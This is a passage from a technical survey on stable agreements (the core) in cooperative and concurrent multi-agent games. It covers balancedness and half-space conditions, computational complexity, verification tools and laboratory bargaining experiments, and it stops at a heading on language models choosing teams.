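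Najib proves that when a coalition must guarantee one average and a temporal goal, finite memory is enough for any average strictly below the best possible one. The designer can therefore make the loss from finite memory as small as they like, but it can still leave two agents without a stable plan. Suppose two agents can either work separately, which pays each 1 per round forever, or start a joint operation. Either agent can insist on working separately. The joint operation can serve agent 1, who then gets 4 per round while agent 2 gets nothing, or it can serve agent 2, with the payoffs reversed. Each changeover takes one unpaid round.

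An agent blocks any agreement that gives it a payoff below 1, which it can secure by working separately, so a joint operation must keep serving both. If the agents change over every 100 rounds, both would gain by changing over every 200. They can improve any other finite-memory schedule in the same way, so the core is empty. With unlimited memory, they can keep lengthening the intervals so that changeovers take up a vanishing share of the time. Each agent then gets exactly 2, and the plan is stable.

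The two-agent theorem therefore requires unlimited memory. The exception matters little in practice, because real agents would probably ignore such tiny gains. If they leave only for a gain above some fixed amount, a schedule with long enough intervals is stable.

### The half-space condition

With more agents, the core may be empty for more serious reasons. Gutierrez and colleagues give an exact condition for when a mean-payoff game has a stable plan. They state it for finite-memory plans, but their proof also takes for granted that agents can reach limiting payoffs exactly, so it fails in the changeover example unless memory is unlimited. The condition has four steps:

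1. Treat each coalition S as one player and all the outsiders as its opponent. In each round, S picks a joint action, and the outsiders see it and reply. Each state carries a vector of rewards, one for each member of S. Seeing the action gives the outsiders no extra advantage, because under the cautious definition their response can already depend on the whole strategy of S.
2. Work out V(S), the mean payoffs that S can guarantee its members. To hold S down, the outsiders never need to remember more than the current state and the latest action of S, so only finitely many of their strategies matter. Against any one of these, S can steer the system into some region and divide its time there among the region's loops. Each loop has an average reward vector, and S can achieve any weighted average of these vectors, along with everything below it. The result is a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.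 S may have several regions to choose from, but it must be ready for every strategy of the outsiders, and putting these possibilities together makes V(S) a finite union of polyhedra.
3. For each polyhedron, choose one side and require the agreement to lie on it or beyond it. Each side is the boundary of a half-space, the set of vectors that satisfy one linear inequality. S can block an agreement exactly when its members' payoffs lie strictly inside one of the polyhedra, so an agreement that meets these requirements is safe from S.
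4. Do the same for every coalition, including N, and check whether N can achieve a payoff vector that meets all the chosen requirements. The core is non-empty exactly when at least one combination of choices allows this.

Gutierrez and colleagues apply the condition to the version of the three-agent game in which staying in P gives each agent a payoff of 1. Each pair has a single polyhedron with two sides, so there are two ways to satisfy the condition. The agents' payoffs under the agreement are x₁, x₂ and x₃.

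| Pair | Payoffs it can guarantee | What the agreement must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 | x₂ ≥ 2 or x₃ ≥ 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | x₁ ≥ 1 or x₃ ≥ 2 |

If we choose the requirement of 1 in every row, each agent must get at least 1, and the agents can achieve this by staying in P. As shown earlier, no single agent can block this plan, nor can all three together.

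The other seven combinations each require a payoff of 2 for at least one agent. Agent 1 gets 2 only in R, which pays (2, 1, 0) and fails the second row. Agent 2 gets 2 only in B, which fails the third row, and agent 3 gets 2 only in Y, which fails the first. The only stable payoff vector is therefore (1, 1, 1), which lies on the boundary of what each pair can guarantee.

In the original game, staying in P yields a payoff of −1, so no outcome gives every agent at least 1. All eight combinations fail, and the core is empty.

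Gutierrez and colleagues mention subsidies as a possible way to create a stable plan where none exists, and the table also helps to find a suitable subsidy. In the original game, R already satisfies the first and third rows. It would satisfy the second if agent 3 got 1 in R instead of 0, so a sponsor could make R stable by paying agent 3 an extra 1 per round in R. If the agents could pay each other, the sponsor would need to pay 1.5, the cost of stability calculated earlier.

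### Why balanced weights are not enough

For a TU game, the four steps reduce to the Bondareva–Shapley test. V(S) is a single half-space, x(S) ≤ v(S), so there is nothing to choose, and each coalition requires x(S) ≥ v(S). If the core is empty, these inequalities are incompatible with a total payoff of v(N), and balanced weights prove it.

In a mean-payoff game, a coalition's requirement contains an "or". For example, agents 1 and 2 will stay if agent 1 gets a payoff of 2 or agent 2 gets a payoff of 1, and no fixed list of linear inequalities can express this. Showing that the core is empty therefore means ruling out every combination of options, and each combination may need a different argument. With ten agents and two options for every pair, the pairs alone would give 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion.

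The set of payoffs that N can achieve may also have gaps, which we cannot detect by comparing weighted totals. In the original three-agent game, N can achieve (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), but not their average, (1, 1, 1). Whatever weights we give the agents' payoffs, at least one of the three achievable outcomes has a weighted total at least as high as that of (1, 1, 1), so the totals cannot rule out (1, 1, 1).

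The half-space condition handles such gaps and, unlike Scarf's condition, is necessary as well as sufficient. But it stays much closer to the definition of the core than the balancedness test does, and mainly organises the search for payoffs that no coalition can beat. Its main benefit is that it limits this search. Gutierrez and colleagues use it to prove that if a stable plan exists, one exists whose payoffs are fractions with a number of digits that grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. A computer can therefore look for payoffs first, without searching through strategies whose memories may be arbitrarily large.

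### The quasi-concavity conjecture

Gutierrez and colleagues also want a simpler property for identifying in advance which games have stable plans. They conjecture that quasi-concavity, a preference for compromise, plays a vital role. Scarf's existence result for the alpha-core relies on this property. In 2015, Metin Uyanık relaxed that result's continuity assumption, which brings it closer to games with discrete actions. Neither result applies directly to concurrent games.

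The conjecture still appears to be open. It needs a precise statement before anyone can prove it, because agents who choose between H and T have no obvious compromise.

Taking turns is a natural way to meet the quasi-concavity requirement. If agents divide their time between two plans, each agent's mean payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs from the two, so it is never below the lower one. But being able to take turns does not guarantee a stable plan. In the earlier variant of the three-agent game, where R, B and Y each last one round and then lead back to P, visiting them in turn gave each agent an average of 0 and was stable. Suppose the excluded agent now loses 1 in these states instead of getting 0, so that the payoffs are (2, 1, −1) in R, (−1, 2, 1) in B and (1, −1, 2) in Y. P still gives each agent −1.

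Over a full rotation of six rounds, each agent gets 2 + 1 − 1 from the three states and −3 from P, for an average of −1/6. Agents 1 and 2 can do better by forcing R every time, which gives them averages of ½ and 0. No other plan is stable either. The three agents' payoffs always have a negative total, so at least one agent averages less than 0. To still satisfy all three pairs, the plan must give some agent an average of ½, which requires returning to that agent's best state almost every time. If that state is R, agent 2 averages 0 and agent 3 averages −1, so they gain by forcing B. The same argument applies to the other two states. A useful version of the conjecture would therefore have to restrict what smaller coalitions can do to outsiders, or rely on some compromise other than taking turns.

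### Whether some or every stable plan meets a requirement

In computer science, rational verification means checking which temporal requirements a system's stable outcomes satisfy. If the operator can recommend a plan, only one stable plan needs to meet the requirement. If the agents choose the plan themselves, every stable plan must meet it.

In the earlier example of two robots that each need the other's help, each task takes two rounds and pays 1 to one robot, so their mean payoffs add up to at most ½. If the total is lower, both robots can gain by wasting less time. If it is exactly ½, they can't both gain, and neither can guarantee itself anything alone. The core therefore contains exactly the plans whose payoffs add up to ½.

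Let l and r mark the completion of the two tasks. Alternating between the tasks gives each robot a payoff of ¼ and satisfies GF l ∧ GF r, so some stable plan completes both tasks infinitely often. As noted earlier, this plan needs memory.

Gutierrez and colleagues write that every plan in the core satisfies this requirement. Najib repeats the claim in *Verification of Cooperative and Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* and adds that every plan in the core needs memory. Both statements conflict with the definition of the core that these works use. The robots could do robot 1's task every time, which gives robot 1 a payoff of ½ and robot 2 a payoff of 0, and needs no memory. Robot 1 can't do better and robot 2 can't complete its task alone, so this plan is stable even though the robots never complete robot 2's task. Every stable plan does satisfy the weaker requirement GF(l ∨ r), that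 the robots keep completing tasks of some kind.

The operator could change this answer by letting either robot stop cooperating and send the system to a state where each receives 1/10 per round. Every stable plan would then have to give each robot at least 1/10, so it would have to complete both tasks infinitely often.

Stable plans can also be wasteful. In another example from Gutierrez and colleagues, two agents choose L or R in the first round, and agent 1 gets the same payoff whatever happens. Agent 2 gets 1 if both choose L, −1 if it alone switches to R, and its best payoff if both choose R. Both choosing L is still stable, because agent 1 gains nothing by helping agent 2. An operator who checks only whether a stable plan exists may therefore miss a better one that is also stable.

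For larger games, Gutierrez and colleagues propose a procedure for finding a stable plan that meets a requirement:

1. Choose a payoff vector x and a set of states.
2. Check that in none of these states can a coalition guarantee all its members more than x gives them.
3. Remove all the other states, and look for a run through the rest that meets the requirement and gives every agent at least its payoff in x.

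To find out whether every stable plan meets the requirement, they search for a stable plan that violates it, as with yes/no goals.

Their second step is stricter than the core, which has coalitions compare plans only from the start of the game. Suppose agent 2 can ship goods to agent 1, who can then pay or keep them without paying. If agent 1 pays, each agent averages 1. If it doesn't, agent 1 averages 3 and agent 2 averages −1. If agent 2 doesn't ship, both average 0. Shipping with payment is the only plan in the core. At the start, agent 1 can't guarantee itself more than 0, since agent 2 may refuse to ship.

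But once the goods arrive, agent 1 can guarantee itself 3, so the procedure rejects this plan. It also rejects the other two, because agent 2 would rather not ship than go unpaid, and both agents prefer a paid shipment to none. The search therefore never finds a stable plan, and the procedure reports both that every stable plan includes payment and that every stable plan avoids it. Checking only the start state in the second step would give answers that match the definition. The stricter check is more informative if agents can break their agreement halfway through, but it tests a different kind of stability.

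An empty core causes the same problem even with a correct procedure. The original three-agent game has no stable plans, so "every stable plan reaches R" and "every stable plan avoids R" are both true. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a similar problem with subgame-perfect equilibria, which are strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. In one of its mean-payoff games, a strategy counts as guaranteeing a payoff above 1 only because the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Operators should check that a stable plan exists before relying on a claim about all stable plans. They don't need this check for yes/no goals, because the core is then never empty.

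### Guaranteeing a goal and an average with one strategy

A coalition that considers leaving may have temporal requirements of its own. For example, two robots might want a higher average payoff but also need to keep serving both loading bays. Najib extends the logic ATL\* to cover such cases with the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_Λ ψ, which means that coalition C has a single joint strategy that makes ψ true and meets a list Λ of minimum mean payoffs, whatever the other agents do. The payoffs can belong to individual agents or measure a system-wide quantity such as energy use or the operator's spending. A limit on average spending does not cap the total, because spending in any finite period does not affect the long-run average.

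The payoff and temporal requirements have to be checked together. Najib gives an example with one agent that chooses once between two absorbing states. In one, the proposition p stays true forever and the agent earns nothing. In the other, p is false and the agent earns 1 per round. The agent can keep p true or average 1 per round, but it has no strategy that does both.

Najib's warehouse example shows how such guarantees trade off. As before, the robots can guarantee each production line an average of 1/3 by alternating between the bays, which also satisfies GF d₁ ∧ GF d₂. They can't guarantee both lines more than 1/3. If the other traffic blocks the aisle whenever it can, each delivery takes at least three rounds, one each for staging, recovery and delivery. The visit to recovery subtracts 1 from each line's total, so each delivery adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the combined total, and the combined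 average is at most 2/3. If the robots serve the left bay twice as often as the right, the lines average 5/9 and 1/9.

Without memory, the robots can't even guarantee the temporal goal, because they make the same choices every time they are in a given state. If they all pick the same bay in the staging state, the traffic could leave the aisle clear, and they would serve only that bay. If they pick different bays from each other, they go to recovery every time, and their fixed choices there serve at most one bay. Remembering which bay they served last is enough to guarantee the goal.

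A higher payoff threshold can require unlimited memory. The robots can guarantee the left line an average payoff of 1 by serving only the left bay. They can also guarantee this average while serving both bays infinitely often, but only if their trips to the right bay become ever rarer. If the traffic keeps blocking the aisle, the right line then averages −1/3, even though the robots never stop serving it. An operator who cares about both lines therefore needs a payoff threshold for each line as well as the temporal goal.

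Formulae of this kind can test whether a coalition would leave a particular agreement. Suppose robot 1 works for the left line and robot 2 for the right, and an agreement with the other traffic gives each line an average of 1/4. The two robots can block it, because they can guarantee each line 1/3. They can't block an agreement that gives each line 1/2. A coalition leaves only for strictly higher payoffs, but the logic can only express "at least". Najib proves that the test still works with finite memory, because a coalition that can guarantee all its members more than certain payoffs can also guarantee them at least some fixed fractions that are higher than those payoffs.

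The logic does not directly express that a stable plan exists, because the payoffs a coalition must beat differ from plan to plan, while every threshold in a formula is a number the user fixes in advance. Najib says that this obstacle rules out only the direct translation, and that some less obvious formula might still work. Strategy Logic, which can name individual strategies, could express the core if it also had terms for the payoffs those strategies produce.

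## How hard the tests are to compute

Every test takes a few lines of arithmetic with three agents, but with 20, the right method can finish in seconds while the wrong one in practice never finishes. The right method depends on what the operator knows about the coalitions and on whether payoffs come from a table or from a game that runs forever.

### When the operator knows every coalition's worth

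If agents can pay each other and the operator has a full table of v(S), the sponsor's linear program has one variable per agent and one constraint per coalition. Ten agents give 1,023 constraints, 20 give 1,048,575 and 30 give more than a billion. Ordinary software can handle 20 agents, but 30 are too many for this direct approach.

Filling in the table is often the slower part. If each coalition's worth took one second to compute, the table would take 17 minutes for 10 agents, 12 days for 20 and 34 years for 30.

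The alternative is to list the minimal balanced families once and reuse the list for every game of that size. Bezalel Peleg showed in 1965 how to build the families for one more agent from those already known. Take the four-agent family {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Agent 5 can join any coalitions whose weights sum to 1, such as {1, 2} and {2, 3, 4}, without changing the weights. If it joins only {2, 3, 4}, its total weight is 2/3, so we add {5} with weight 1/3. Another rule splits a coalition into versions with and without the new agent, and a further one combines two families.

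In *Core stability and other applications of minimal balanced collections* (2022), Laplace Mermoud, Grabisch and Sudhölter turned this method into a program and counted 6 families for three agents, 42 for four, 1,292 for five and just over 200,000 for six. Some counts are one lower because they leave out the family that contains only N. For example, *Facets of the Cone of Totally Balanced Games* (2018) gives 5 families for three agents.

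The list of minimal balanced families quickly becomes too long to use as the number of agents grows. *Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) reports that the list has been computed only for up to seven agents, and proves that for large n the number of families approaches 2^(n² − n + 1)/n!. This formula gives about 7 × 10²⁰ for ten agents, but it is only a rough guide for small groups. For six agents it gives 3 million, about 15 times too many. With five agents, the list requires checking 1,292 inequalities, while the linear program has only 31 constraints. The list is still useful when the worths are uncertain, because each family gives an explicit inequality that shows which worths matter.

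Garcia-Segador and colleagues met the same limits when they looked for the smallest reductions in coalition worths that make a game pass the test. Working from the list of families is impossible beyond seven agents. Adding a variable for each agent's share removes the need for the list and makes the problem solvable for up to 12 agents. Their own algorithm handles 20 agents in a few seconds. It searches only over divisions x of v(N), because once x is fixed, the best reduction for each coalition is the amount by which v(S) exceeds x(S), or zero if it doesn't.

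### Games with a short description

In a large group, most coalitions earn no more together than their parts could earn separately. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, use this to describe games compactly. They list only the coalitions that do earn more, and value any other coalition at the most it can earn by splitting into listed ones. For example, two delivery companies that work in different cities don't need to be listed as a pair.

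A proposed division is easy to check because only the listed coalitions matter. If any other coalition can block the division, so can at least one of the listed coalitions it splits into. Deciding whether any stable division exists is NP-complete, with or without transfers, so a correct "yes" has a short proof, but no known method is fast in every case.

The proof for games with transfers builds a hard covering problem into v(N). Take 3m agents and a list of triples of them, each worth 3, and add two more agents, x and y. The 3m agents are worth 6m together with x and 6m together with y, and the pair {x, y} is also worth 6m. Weights of ½ on these three coalitions give a total of 9m, so the core is empty unless v(N) is at least 9m. It reaches 9m only if m of the triples cover all 3m agents without overlapping, and deciding whether such a cover exists is NP-complete. For games without transfers,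 Conitzer and Sandholm use three agents whose pairs have exactly the payoffs of the three-agent game. A fourth agent can stabilise them by joining, but it stays only if the covering problem has a solution.

In both cases, the difficulty lies in working out what all the agents can achieve together. With transfers, if the description includes v(N), a linear program with one constraint per listed coalition quickly determines whether a stable agreement exists. Without transfers, the test only has to compare each listed outcome for N with each listed coalition, although there may be very many outcomes. But if agents can pay each other only while all of them cooperate, the problem stays NP-complete even when the description includes what N can achieve. This happens when an operator offers a payment channel that closes to agents who leave.

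### Adding only the constraints that matter

Constraint generation avoids writing out a constraint for every coalition. For games with transfers, it works as follows:

1. Solve the sponsor's program with only the constraints for N and for single agents.
2. If the smallest sufficient payout exceeds v(N), stop, because the core is empty.
3. Otherwise, take the payments x that the program found and look for the coalition with the largest shortfall, v(S) − x(S). If no coalition has a positive shortfall, x is stable.
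4. If one does, add its constraint and solve the program again.

In the warehouse, where the agents can earn 36 together, the first solution might be (22, 10, 4). Agents 2 and 3 then receive 14 but could earn 16 on their own. Adding their constraint might give (20, 10, 6), which is stable, so the method can stop without adding the constraints for the other two pairs. In the three-agent game, the method has to add the constraints for all three pairs before the payout rises to 4.5, which shows that the core is empty.

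The third step is the hardest because it searches all the coalitions. It is easy for Conitzer and Sandholm's compact games, where only the listed coalitions matter, and for convex games, where a polynomial-time method finds the largest shortfall. In other games, an operator may have to rely on a search that can miss coalitions. Such a search can still prove that the core is empty, because the constraints already found are enough to show it, but a finding that x is stable could be wrong if the search missed a coalition that would do better on its own.

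### Encoding games without transfers

When payoffs cannot be transferred, V(S) may be far too large to list. Greco and colleagues describe it with mixed-integer constraints, which are linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. In their example of the three brothers, let aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ be the numbers of 1-, 2-, 5- and 10-cent coins that brother i receives. His share in cents is

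xᵢ = aᵢ + 2bᵢ + 5cᵢ + 10dᵢ.

The brothers' shares of each kind of coin must add up to the 100, 70, 50 and 30 in the box, and their mother's rule becomes x₁ ≥ (10/8)x₂ and x₂ ≥ (8/5)x₃. There are almost 9 trillion ways to hand out the coins, but nine lines can describe all the permitted ones.

The same technique can test whether a coalition S can block an agreement x. We look for the largest t such that some vector in V(S) gives every member i of S at least xᵢ + t. S can block x exactly when this t is positive.

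Whole-number variables can also express the "or" in a coalition's requirements. In the three-agent game, agents 1 and 2 stay if x₁ ≥ 2 or x₂ ≥ 1. Since no payoff is below −1, we can write this as

x₁ ≥ 2 − 3z and x₂ ≥ 1 − 3(1 − z),

where z is 0 or 1. If z is 0, the first requirement applies and the second has no effect, and if z is 1, the reverse holds. Ten agents with two options per pair then need 45 such variables, and a solver can often rule out large groups of the 35 trillion combinations at once. Mixed-integer programs are still NP-hard in general, and this one requires knowing what each coalition can guarantee.

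### Games that run forever

In a concurrent game, even finding out what a coalition can guarantee is hard. Two papers by Gutierrez and colleagues establish how hard the main questions are, one for agents with LTL goals and the other for agents with mean payoffs and finite-memory strategies. The table covers games with at least two agents.

| Agents' aims | Question | Class | Meaning of the class |
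|---|---|---|---|
| LTL goals | Does a stable plan exist? | – | The answer is always yes |
| LTL goals | Can a given coalition guarantee its goals? | 2EXPTIME | Time can grow like 2^(2^n) with input size n |
| LTL goals | Is a given plan stable? | 2EXPTIME | As above |
| LTL goals | Does some (or every) stable plan meet an LTL requirement? | 2EXPTIME | As above |
| LTL goals | Does a given departure benefit a coalition? | PSPACE | Memory use stays moderate, but time may grow exponentially |
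| Mean payoffs | Can a given coalition guarantee given averages? | coNP | A "no" has a short proof |
| Mean payoffs | Does a stable plan exist? | Third level of the polynomial hierarchy | The question has three alternating layers of "there is" and "for every" |
| Mean payoffs | Is a given plan stable? | PSPACE | As above for PSPACE |
| Mean payoffs | Does some (or every) stable plan meet an LTL requirement? | PSPACE | As above for PSPACE |
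| Mean payoffs | Does some (or every) stable plan meet a GR(1) requirement? | Third level | As above for the third level |

Every problem except the first is as hard as any in its class. For 2EXPTIME, this means that no method is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of the other classes, but nobody has proved it.

These are worst cases, and the input size includes the whole game. If 20 agents have two actions each, a full description lists 1,048,576 combinations of actions for every state. For LTL goals, however, the double exponential comes from the length of the formulae. The standard method turns a goal into an automaton that tracks whether the run is meeting it, and this automaton can be enormous. A short goal such as GF d₁ needs only two states, so the tests may be quite practical for a few agents with simple goals.

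Checking one particular departure is easier because the coalition's strategy is fixed, so we can build it into the game and look for a single run in which the outsiders make some member fail.

The requirement in the mean-payoff rows is also an LTL formula, but the computational complexity is lower than for LTL goals because the formula belongs to the operator. All the agents together only have to produce one run that satisfies it, whereas a coalition with an LTL goal has to achieve that goal however the outsiders respond. Najib shows that the problem is again 2EXPTIME-complete when a coalition must guarantee both a temporal goal and an average payoff. With several averages and unlimited memory, it is unknown whether any algorithm can always give an answer.

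The three layers in the existence question follow from the definition of the core, which requires some payoff vector such that, for every coalition and every improvement it might seek, the outsiders have some response that prevents the improvement. The corresponding question for Nash equilibria is only NP-complete, two levels lower, because outsiders can punish a single agent in the same way whatever it tries. Their best response to a coalition depends on the payoffs it is aiming for.

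### Why checking a plan can be harder than finding out whether one exists

With mean payoffs, checking a plan is harder than deciding whether any stable plan exists, because short programs can produce very long runs. Suppose ten robots follow fixed routines that repeat every 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 rounds. Their programs need only 129 internal states in total, but their joint behaviour repeats only after about 6.5 billion rounds. A computer may have to follow the whole cycle to find the average payoffs. This takes little memory, because the computer can keep just a running total and the current state, but it may take a great deal of time.

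Answering the existence question doesn't require this work, because the half-space condition lets the algorithm look for payoffs without constructing the programs that produce them. The same caveat about memory applies.

If every agent's strategy is memoryless, the run starts repeating after at most as many rounds as the game has states, and checking a plan is only coNP-complete. An operator can get much of the same benefit by requiring anyone who proposes a plan to write out its repeating cycle. The payoffs can then be computed by addition, though someone still has to check for blocking coalitions.

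### Cheaper requirements

GR(1) is a restricted form of LTL that lowers the cost of verification. Its formulae say that if certain things happen infinitely often, certain other things do too:

(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF θ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF θₖ).

Each ψ and θ is a condition on a single state. A run satisfies the formula if every θ holds infinitely often or some ψ holds only finitely often. One such formula is "if the aisle is clear infinitely often, both bays receive service infinitely often."

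As with mean payoffs, only the states that a run keeps revisiting matter, so we can describe the run by the share of time it spends on each transition and use small linear programs to check the payoffs and the formula together. This step needs PSPACE with full LTL but only polynomial time with GR(1). For GR(1), deciding whether some stable plan meets the requirement is therefore no harder than deciding whether any stable plan exists.

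GR(1) in this form cannot state that the fire exit always stays clear. An operator can still check, with the same amount of computation, whether some stable plan keeps it clear, by searching only for runs that avoid states where the exit is blocked. The check must still let coalitions that consider leaving use those states, because the operator's requirement does not limit what they can do.

The corrected version of Gutierrez and colleagues' procedure, which looks for blocking coalitions only in the start state, takes no more computation than the original, so the complexity classes in the table stay the same.

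### Software

The open-source tool MCMAS can check ATL\* formulae on games written in its own modelling language, and Gutierrez and colleagues point out that this includes their formula for the core with LTL goals. For ten agents, the formula as written contains 58,025 checks of whether a coalition can guarantee its goals, because it repeats coalitions for each possible set of winners. There are only 1,023 different coalitions, so an engineer can check each one once and then look for plans with a winner in every coalition that passes.

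Other tools look for equilibria instead of the core. EVE, released in 2018, takes agents with LTL goals and determines whether a Nash equilibrium exists and whether some or all equilibria satisfy a given property. PRISM-games 3.0, from 2020, handles games with chance events and can compute equilibria between coalitions, treating each coalition as a single player. Neither tests whether an arbitrary group could gain by leaving. In the earlier example where two agents each control one proposition, such a tool would accept the outcome in which both fail because it is an equilibrium.

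The strong core, in which outsiders punish a coalition only if the current winners still win, needs a Strategy Logic formula outside the fragment MCMAS supports. Gutierrez and colleagues' method for checking its properties can take triple-exponential time. For mean payoffs, they and Najib provide algorithms but no software. An engineer with a small game could build a test from existing parts by computing what each coalition can guarantee and passing the results to a mixed-integer solver. The first step alone takes exponential time with Romain Brenguier and Jean-François Raskin's 2015 algorithm.

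## Whether people and AI agents reach the agreements the core predicts

A game that passes the balancedness test has a stable agreement, but the agents still have to find it, accept how it divides the payoffs and turn down other deals. People have bargained over small cooperative games in laboratories since the 1950s, and they often reach outcomes outside the core.

Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering published one of the first such experiments in 1954. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes how they allowed only a few kinds of bid, hid the players' identities from one another and paid them in proportion to their winnings. The experimenters found mixed support for the theories they tested. In symmetric games, players often just agreed on equal shares. The experimenters recommended that future studies reshuffle the groups, because people who keep meeting treat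 a series of games as one long game. They also recommended using asymmetric games that have no obviously fair division.

### Does passing the test bring people together?

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining Experiment*, mostly followed this advice. They recruited 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo, who played ten games in groups of three. In each game, players A, B and C could earn 120 points together and nothing alone, and only the amount each pair could earn varied between games. For up to five minutes, any player could propose a coalition and a division of its points. Everyone saw every offer, and an offer became binding once all members of the proposed coalition accepted it. Half the sessions also had a chat window.

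These games are superadditive, so they pass the balancedness test if half the sum of the three pairs' worths is at most 120. The table sorts the games by margin, which is 120 minus this half-sum. Each game has results from 120 groups.

| Worths of AB, AC, BC | Weighted total | Margin | Grand coalitions | Splits in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 90 | 155 | −35 | 19 | core empty |
| 120, 100, 70 | 145 | −25 | 12 | core empty |
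| 120, 100, 50 | 135 | −15 | 11 | core empty |
| 100, 90, 70 | 130 | −10 | 26 | core empty |
| 120, 100, 30 | 125 | −5 | 14 | core empty |
| 100, 90, 50 | 120 | 0 | 31 | 1 |
| 100, 90, 30 | 110 | 10 | 31 | 6 |
| 90, 70, 50 | 105 | 15 | 63 | 37 |
| 90, 70, 30 | 95 | 25 | 51 | 32 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 75 | 45 | 109 | 109 |

The grand coalition formed in 82 of 600 groups when the core was empty and in 285 of 600 when it was not. Shinoda and Funaki conclude that a non-empty core strongly encourages everyone to cooperate. The difference is large, but the rate barely changed at a margin of zero, where the theorem separates empty cores from non-empty ones. In four of the five games that fail the test, A and B can earn all 120 points without C, so they have little reason to include C. In the fifth, which fails by 10 points, 26 groups formed the grand coalition. In the two games that differ from it only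 in a lower worth for BC, and that pass with margins of 0 and 10, the number was 31. The grand coalition became common only when the margin was larger.

The splits match the core even less well. In games with a non-empty core, 285 groups formed the grand coalition, and 185 of them chose a division in the core. But 109 of those 185 were in the last game, where an equal split of 40 each is stable, and 69 groups chose that split. In the game with a margin of zero, the only stable division is (70, 30, 20), and one group out of 120 agreed on it. Overall, fewer than a third of the groups that had a stable agreement available reached one.

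A second experiment varies the size of the margin and the fairness of the stable agreements separately. In *An Experimental Implementation of the Core*, Leng had 630 students bargain in groups of three over 150 points, for 30 periods. The games come in two versions. In the second, the pair AC is worth 20 points more than in the first and BC is worth 20 less. This leaves the margin unchanged but moves 20 points from B to A in every stable agreement. With a margin of zero, for example, the only stable division is (70, 60, 20) in the first version and (90, 40, 20) in the second.

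| Margin | Grand coalitions, first version | Grand coalitions, second version |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 14% | 7% |
| 0 | 43% | 25% |
| 15 | 76% | 41% |
| 60 | 90% | 90% |

Raising the margin from −15 to 0 roughly tripled the share of grand coalitions. That looks more like the effect the theorem predicts, although the same change also doubled what C adds to A and B's earnings, from 10 points to 20. But the share of grand coalitions differs almost as much between columns as between rows. At a margin of 15, moving the core away from equality cut the share from 76% to 41%, even though the balancedness test gives exactly the same result in both versions. The difference disappears only at a margin of 60, where an equal split is stable in both.

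As players gained experience, they formed the grand coalition more often in the second version with a margin of 15, reaching 56% of the games in the last 15 periods, compared with 41% over the whole experiment. The average split with a margin of zero also moved closer to (90, 40, 20).

One might expect groups with an empty core to go round in circles until time runs out. Leng's almost never did. They failed to agree in at most 0.14% of games, and in the second half of the experiment they finished in about 19 seconds, faster than any other groups. Groups with the largest core took longer and failed to agree 4% to 6% of the time. When the core was empty, two players usually closed a deal quickly and left the third with nothing. This cost less than it might seem. Leng's average payoffs imply that these groups collected 84% to 86% of the 150 points, about the same as groups with a single stable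 agreement. (Leng's own efficiency figures for the empty-core games, 74% and 76%, don't match those payoffs.)

### Equal splits and overlooked partners

The pattern is similar in other games with an empty core. Willinger and co-authors had groups play a symmetric three-person game of this kind repeatedly, and more than 86% of the coalitions that formed were pairs. The members usually split their earnings equally, and did so more often as they gained experience. Tremewan and Vanberg (2016) let groups of three decide by majority, in continuous time, how to share a stream of payments. One player got nothing from two-thirds of the payments, and the other two split almost half of those equally. Every such deal can be blocked, as in the majority vote described earlier, but people often kept to the equal split between two.

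Equal division also matters when a stable agreement is sure to exist. He, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Matching with Transfers*, studied markets in which people on two sides pair up and bargain over each pair's surplus. Who matched with whom and how much surplus they produced depended on whether an equal split was in the core, although standard cooperative theory predicts no such effect. *Coalition Formation in a Five-Person Market Game*, an older experiment in which eleven groups of five students played market games, compared four solution concepts and found that none fully explained the results.

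Reinhard Selten proposed a weaker standard in 1972 that fits such behaviour better. An agreement is in his equal division core if no coalition could make all its members better off by leaving and splitting its worth equally. Of the 367 grand coalitions in Shinoda and Funaki's experiment, 262 met this standard, and most of the rest were equal three-way splits. An operator can easily check this standard because each coalition has only one possible counteroffer. But it describes what people tend to accept, and an agent that searches for uneven counteroffers would break many of these agreements.

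People also overlook coalitions. B and C often competed to be A's partner and gave away so much that they would have done better with each other. Suppose AC is worth 100 and BC is worth 50, and C gets A to join by accepting only 20. B gets nothing, so B and C could pair up and take 25 each. Shinoda and Funaki found many deals with this flaw, and suggest that players didn't regard the pair with the lowest worth as a real option. The core excludes any deal that a coalition could improve on, even if its members are unlikely to think of forming it.

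How people bargain can matter more than the worths of the coalitions. In 2012, Nagel, Nash and colleagues had used the same ten games in *The Agencies Method for Coalition Formation in Experimental Games*. Their players voted for one member of the group to divide the points, and the groups and roles stayed fixed throughout. Shinoda and Funaki report that almost all of these groups formed the grand coalition, even in the games with an empty core, and that more than half split the points equally. A player who took everything in one round could expect the others to retaliate in the next. In Shinoda and Funaki's own experiment, keeping the same groups made no clear difference by itself, but groups that stayed together and could also chat cooperated more often. An operator who wants agents to work together can therefore do much to encourage cooperation by choosing the procedure, even when the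 game fails the test and no agreement is stable.

The evidence supports the core more strongly when payoffs can't be transferred. *An Experimental Test of the Core in a Simple N-Person Cooperative Nonsidepayment Game* (Berl, McKelvey and colleagues, 1976) reports two series of experiments, 17 in total, in which three or five people chose a point on a two-dimensional map by majority rule. Each person was paid according to how close the point was to their own ideal, and they could not discuss or make side payments. Both series strongly supported the core when it was non-empty. Seventeen groups is a small sample, but the result makes sense because, without side payments, nobody can tempt a partner away by offering a new split.

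There is little evidence on whether people and AI agents reach the agreements the core predicts. *Humans and the core partition* suggests one reason is that it is much harder to run enough trials of cooperative games than of non-cooperative ones, most of which need only two players.

### Language models choosing teams

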